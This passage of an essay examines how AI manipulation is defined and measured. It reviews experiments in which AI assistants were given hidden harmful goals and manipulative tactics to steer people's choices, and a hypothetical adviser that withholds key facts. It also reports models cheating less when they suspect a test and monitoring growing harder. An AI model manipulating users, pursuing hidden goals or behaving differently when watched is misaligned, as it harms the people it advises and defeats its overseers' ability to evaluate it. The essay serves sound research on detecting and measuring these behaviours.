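It is harder to say whether the adviser is careless in Klenk's sense, because it has to give patients a reason to follow its recommendation. If it recommended surgery to just one more person who needs the drug, only 30 of the 61 people who got that message would need the operation. Patients' belief that they need surgery would fall below 50%, and they would all refuse. But the adviser gives them only as much reason as it needs to. A tester could expose this with patients who believe whatever it says. An adviser that cared about patients' reasons would still give them reasons, while this one would recommend surgery to all 100.

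### Who decides what counts as a weakness?

The honest adviser passed because the replacement patients were defined to give each message the weight it deserved. If we instead treat trust itself as the weakness, the replacement patients believe only what they can verify. Reporting every result then persuades none of the 30, and the honest adviser fails. Fear raises a similar problem. Someone with no fear of dying would have little reason to accept any treatment, so the tester has to leave in some fear, but can't look up how much the facts warrant.

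Comparing the patient with an ideal reasoner who has no weaknesses would wrongly count ordinary help as exploiting a weakness. For example, when a maths tutor points out a wrong minus sign, the correction changes the student's answer, but it would change nothing for an ideal reasoner, who would never have made the mistake. The same problem arises when someone explains a proof or reminds a patient to take a pill.

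A defender could say that the tutor repairs the weakness while the frightening adviser exploits it. This seems right, but to apply the distinction we have to check whether the influence moves people towards or away from the answer that the ideal reasoner would give. That makes the ideal reasoner the baseline, with the same problems it had as a standard for informed choice. For example, an adviser who scares only the patients who need surgery would not count as manipulative.

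We could also let people decide for themselves which kinds of influence they accept. Before the conversation starts, one patient might ask the adviser not to rush them, and another might ask it to scare them if the illness is serious. This fits Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation stops people from making decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own. But it only works for weaknesses people know about. Susser and colleagues worry most about influences that people couldn't easily notice, and a patient can't ask an adviser to avoid exploiting a bias they have never heard of.

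Susser and colleagues think we may tolerate more influence over what we buy than over how we vote. A countdown clock on a shoe sale may be merely annoying, while a false deadline for registering to vote would be much worse, even if both exploited the same fear of missing out.

### How developers word it

AI developers have adopted the idea of bypassing without settling these questions. Anthropic defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and it allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. These two conditions are close to Noggle's ideals for emotion and attention. Under this definition, a warning about a real danger could frighten a patient and still be legitimate.

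Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who needed a definition they could measure, treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that influences people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". It can work by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, supplies relevant facts and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

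The adviser that favours operations doesn't fit either description well. Its patients know its goals, and its message withstands their scrutiny, but it withholds the most relevant fact. It is debatable whether it misrepresents information, since patients who know its policy understand exactly what its message "have the operation" means.

Under DeepMind's definition, manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it undermines the person's ability to deliberate even if the outcome is good. A patient frightened into an operation they needed has therefore been harmed, but comparing their decision with the one they would have made if informed would miss this. The definition also includes the word "deliberately", so it again depends on intent, at least as written.

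To measure the process, the researchers count eight cues in a model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means turning people against some group or person
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Akbulut and colleagues chose these from a longer list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Several, such as guilt trips, are done openly, so this measure avoids the main weakness of defining manipulation as hidden influence.

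*CogManip* requires manipulation to be covert, but some of the tactics it covers usually aren't. It groups its 15 dimensions into information, emotions and strategy. The strategic group includes pretending to be aligned with the user and seeming to concede a point so that they lower their guard, and both tactics have to be covert to work. But the emotional group includes coercion, which victims usually notice.

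Klenk warns that designers will look for whatever their chosen definition describes and may overlook what it leaves out. Klenk thinks Kenton and colleagues' definition instead covers so much that a system designed around it may have too many requirements to meet. There may also be moral and practical reasons to prefer one definition to another, besides how well it matches the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", but Klenk says nobody has settled how much weight those reasons deserve.

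A list of cues is easy to apply but may be risky to train against. A commenter on Turner's post observed that an AI remains free to use any form of manipulation its designers forgot to define. For example, the adviser that favours operations needs no guilt, fear, false promises or false urgency. Each of its messages could be a polite sentence recommending one treatment or the other, so a developer who penalised all eight cues would leave its policy unchanged.

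## What experiments use as their point of comparison

In an experiment, the control group is the baseline. Counting cues would miss the adviser that favours operations, but a clinic could detect it with a trial that randomly assigns patients to that adviser or to a control group. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients who use the adviser have surgery. If the control patients chat with an AI about something else and none of them has surgery, the adviser's effect is 60 percentage points. If they use an adviser that reports every result and 30 of every 100 have surgery, the effect is 30 points. If they read a leaflet that argues for surgery and 45 of every 100 have it, the effect is 15 points.

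### A helpful assistant as the control

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three imaginary problems each, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each problem, participants rated four options, talked to an AI based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers had designed one option to be the best and the other three to be harmful. In the money problems, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one that was over budget, and one with a subscription that became expensive.

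The control group got an assistant instructed to help them without bias. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal. It would earn 100 points if the person chose a particular harmful option, 50 if they chose either of the other harmful options, and none if they chose the best one. A third group's assistant had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

| Problem and assistant | Choice got worse | Choice got better | Changed either way |
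|---|---|---|---|
| Money, helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 60.0% |
| Money, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| Money, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 64.0% |
| Emotions, helpful | 12.8% | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Emotions, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 54.0% |
| Emotions, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 54.5% |

In the money problems, the helpful assistant changed people's choices almost as often as the manipulative ones did, but in a different direction. Sabour and colleagues could measure the direction only because they had decided in advance which option was best. Their experiment is therefore close to the definitions that compare a person's choice with an informed one. It also resembles the test that removes the AI's stake, except that it compares people's choices rather than the AI's messages.

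The helpful assistant is a questionable baseline, because people's choices got worse in 28% of the money problems after they talked to it. Some of these people switched from one harmful option to another, so they may not have ended up worse off. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own biases may have influenced the control group. They had no group that thought about the problem without an assistant and rated the options again. If, hypothetically, 10% of such a group had made worse choices, the effect of the hidden goal would be 51 percentage points instead of 33, and the helpful assistant would have an effect of 18.

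In the money problems, nobody who used the helpful assistant mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. When the assistant had a hidden goal, 13% did, and when it also had tactics, 29% did. Each group had only about 38 people, so the gap between 13% and 29% could be due to chance. Most people didn't mention any influence, though the researchers hadn't asked them directly whether the assistant had an ulterior motive.

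### One-sided cards as the control

In Google DeepMind's nine experiments, the control group turned over cards with short arguments instead of talking to an AI. Akbulut and colleagues asked people for their view on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to argue for one side. One version was also told to use manipulative cues, while the other was told only to pursue the goal without deceiving people or making things up. The control group's cards also favoured one side.

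Here is how many people changed sides, among those who had started out disagreeing with what the AI or the cards argued for:

| Topic | Cards | AI with a goal | AI with a goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI looks much more persuasive about finance than about health. This may be partly because the health cards it was compared with were more persuasive than the finance cards. The health cards showed invented reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards gave the views of stock analysts. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the AI given only a goal would have beaten them by 16 points instead of 27.

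The choice of cards matters even more for people who already agreed with the message. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. In finance, 17% of people who saw cards strengthened their view, compared with 42% of those who talked to the AI with only a goal. In health, talking to that AI about supplements was significantly less effective than reading reviews of them, with 50% strengthening their view compared with 58%. The health conversations may also have been worse. Participants found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it duller.

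With one-sided cards as the control, the experiment measures what a conversation adds to ordinary advocacy. Balanced cards would probably have made the AI's effect look larger, because fewer people in the control group would have changed their minds.

### Counting techniques and measuring effects

DeepMind's researchers also used another AI model to label the replies in the public policy conversations. At least one of the eight cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the AI given only a goal. But only about 3 percentage points more people changed sides after talking to the AI instructed to manipulate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

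People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked some group or made them doubt the people and institutions around them. The researchers didn't assign these cues at random, so this doesn't show that fear and guilt made people less likely to be persuaded. The AI might have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting its arguments.

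Labelling the techniques used in a conversation comes closest to the definitions of manipulation as bypassing someone's reasoning. A tester can do this from the transcript alone, and an attempt to frighten a patient counts even if the patient isn't frightened. Measuring the effect on people's choices comes closest to the definitions of influence as a difference from a baseline. This method would detect the adviser that favours operations, but it also counts the effect of honest advice.

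Even a count of techniques needs a comparison to show what caused them. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with simulated users, they included a version where the AI was told to help the user decide and had no side to argue for. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies. When the AI had a side to argue for but no instructions to manipulate, the figure was 22.3%. In these conversations, arguing for a side seems to account for most of the cues that appeared without instructions to manipulate.

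### Off-topic chats, single messages and human experts

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, has more than one comparison group. Some participants had a full conversation with an AI about a topic they had answered questions on, and others read a single message the AI had written for them. The control groups talked to an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

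A chat about cats takes up the participant's time and gets them used to talking to an AI, but it gives them no information about the conspiracy theory. It is therefore close to silence as a baseline, and all the effects of accurate information count as influence. Comparing the full conversation with the single message measures only how much the back-and-forth adds. The single message would be the better control for a tester who thought that sending people accurate facts was legitimate but that wearing them down over many turns was not.

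*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, and its control group talks to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, so its measured effect is larger when compared with the neutral chat than with the humans. But being more persuasive than an expert doesn't make an AI manipulative. An AI that only matches the experts could still be manipulative, because the experts may use manipulative techniques themselves. Telling participants whether their partner was an AI could also change the result, since people may give the same argument more or less weight depending on who makes it.

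In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), 120 people each completed twelve tasks with AI replies, some manipulative and some neutral. The neutral replies had a similar meaning but left out manipulative framing, such as presenting advice as coming from an expert. Of these controls, this one comes closest to testing whether a message works by exploiting a weakness, because the framing changes while the content stays roughly the same. It works less well when the framing also gives people relevant information, such as the fact that a surgeon really did recommend a treatment.

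### When everyone in the experiment is manipulated

Other researchers test ways to protect people by exposing all participants to a manipulative AI and warning only some of them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Those who saw labels explaining its tactics and possible motives shifted their beliefs towards its goal 78% less than those who saw none. This figure measures the effect of the warnings but not how much the AI manipulated people, because the study had no comparison group that used an honest AI or skipped the conversation.

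The experiment comes close to testing whether influence persists once people know how it works, and most of it did not. But the warnings also made people see the AI as less reliable and its advice as more biased. Someone who reads that an adviser is manipulating them may discount everything it says, including anything true and useful. To separate this general distrust from the effect of knowing how the influence works, researchers would also have to attach the same kind of warnings to an honest adviser and measure how much of its influence remained.

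The form of a warning also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared an unwarned control group with four other groups. Two learned about manipulative patterns before the conversation, and one of these also did a writing exercise. The other two got warnings during the conversation. One group could dismiss them, while the other had to respond in writing before continuing. Only the group with dismissible warnings differed significantly from the control group in how often people went along with the AI. The same influence could therefore survive one kind of disclosure and not another.

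### Real conversations without a control group

Experiments with recruited volunteers may not reflect what happens when people ask an AI about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", defined as an interaction that gives people less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

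Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an AI writes someone's messages to a partner and the person sends them unchanged. The most common kind of severe potential was for distorting someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048%. Signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Often these people had sent a message the AI drafted and then said they regretted it.

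With no control group, we can't tell what these people would have done without Claude. Someone who regrets an AI-drafted message to an ex-partner might have sent a worse one alone. Using the person's own later judgement as the comparison has the same weakness as scoring Bob by his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Most of the people who came to hold distorted beliefs still held them and didn't express regret, and users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If we count only expressed regret, we therefore miss people whose views changed for good.

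Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably lower bounds, since many people who regret something never go back and tell the AI. The figures could also be too high. The study used Claude models to classify the conversations, and at rates this low a few mistakes matter a lot. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% by itself.

Comparing different periods could partly make up for the missing control group. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed, and people may have become more willing to confide in an AI, so the earlier period is an imperfect baseline for the later models.

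### Short chats, small stakes and artificial judges

An experiment with a conversation of five or ten turns can show that an AI changed someone's mind that day, but it can't show that a year of advice changed what they want. Natural drift is also hard to see in such a short time. A participant who changes their mind after a chat about investment funds may change it back by the weekend, and an experiment that measures people only at the end of the session would miss that.

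Ethical concerns limit the stakes in experiments. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical products, and DeepMind's participants could lose only a small bonus. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to avoid distressing them. This was sensible, but it left out the people who may be easiest to harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users were more vulnerable.

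Testing on simulated users avoids the ethical problem, but they don't behave like real people. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, an AI instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real ones. The researchers attribute the difference to how simulated and real users talk. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured how far real people's beliefs moved when they took advice from an AI with hidden incentives. It criticises earlier work for relying on simulations or on scores that don't track real changes in belief.

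The labels can be unreliable as well. DeepMind's labelling model matched two people's labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases. Experts agreed little with either the model (0.15) or ordinary people (−0.05), on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Typical replies are easier to label than the hard cases, but a subtle manipulator would produce more of the hard ones.

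Sharma and colleagues compared their labels with people's and found that over 95% were within one level of severity. This is a loose standard of agreement, because the scale has only four levels and a "moderate" label is within one level of a "severe" one.

### Models that know they are being tested

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Testers can have another AI review the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of this, but these reviews are becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

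A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

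Experimenters can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by making that suspicion another experimental condition. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of cheating, not manipulation, but a tester could add the same line to conversations with an adviser.

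Test awareness matters most when measuring how often a model manipulates people without being asked. A model instructed to manipulate has little reason to hide that it can, so test awareness matters less when measuring how well manipulation works. Ideally, the baseline would be the same model in ordinary use, where it doesn't suspect a test, but a developer can't run a controlled experiment there without people's consent.

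### Definitions without an experiment

None of these experiments compares people who used an AI adviser with people who had learned everything the AI knew. Sabour and colleagues came closest by writing the best answer themselves, but nobody could do this for a real patient's decision. Gauthier and colleagues measured changes in opinion among users of a social media feed over seven weeks. Researchers could run a similar study of chatbots over a year, although it would be expensive.

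Harm to individuals, as Richens and colleagues define it, is harder to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the adviser. A trial of the adviser that favours operations would show no average effect, because the 30 people it helps cancel out the 30 it harms. Researchers could count the two groups separately if doctors later learned which treatment was better for each patient.

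Researchers have tested several other definitions only on machines. They tested path-specific objectives in simulations and small games, and applied Ward and colleagues' test of intent to AI systems, including GPT-4. In experiments that varied a model's commercial stake, the shoppers or executives were usually simulated. A trial of intent with human users would have to make an outcome certain for some of them, for example by booking their operation, and see whether the adviser stopped arguing for it. A trial of commercial stake would need two groups of real patients, with an adviser that earned a commission in only one group.

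Nobody seems to have measured ParetoUD's requirement that every possible version of a person approve, or Kanwal and Tran's budget for influence. The budget has a formula, which a researcher could apply by asking people about their preferences every week, with and without an AI. Testing ParetoUD would require the views of versions of a person who never existed, such as the conspiracy theorist Bob would have become. Regret reflects the opinion of only one later version of a person, and researchers learn of it only if that person reports it.
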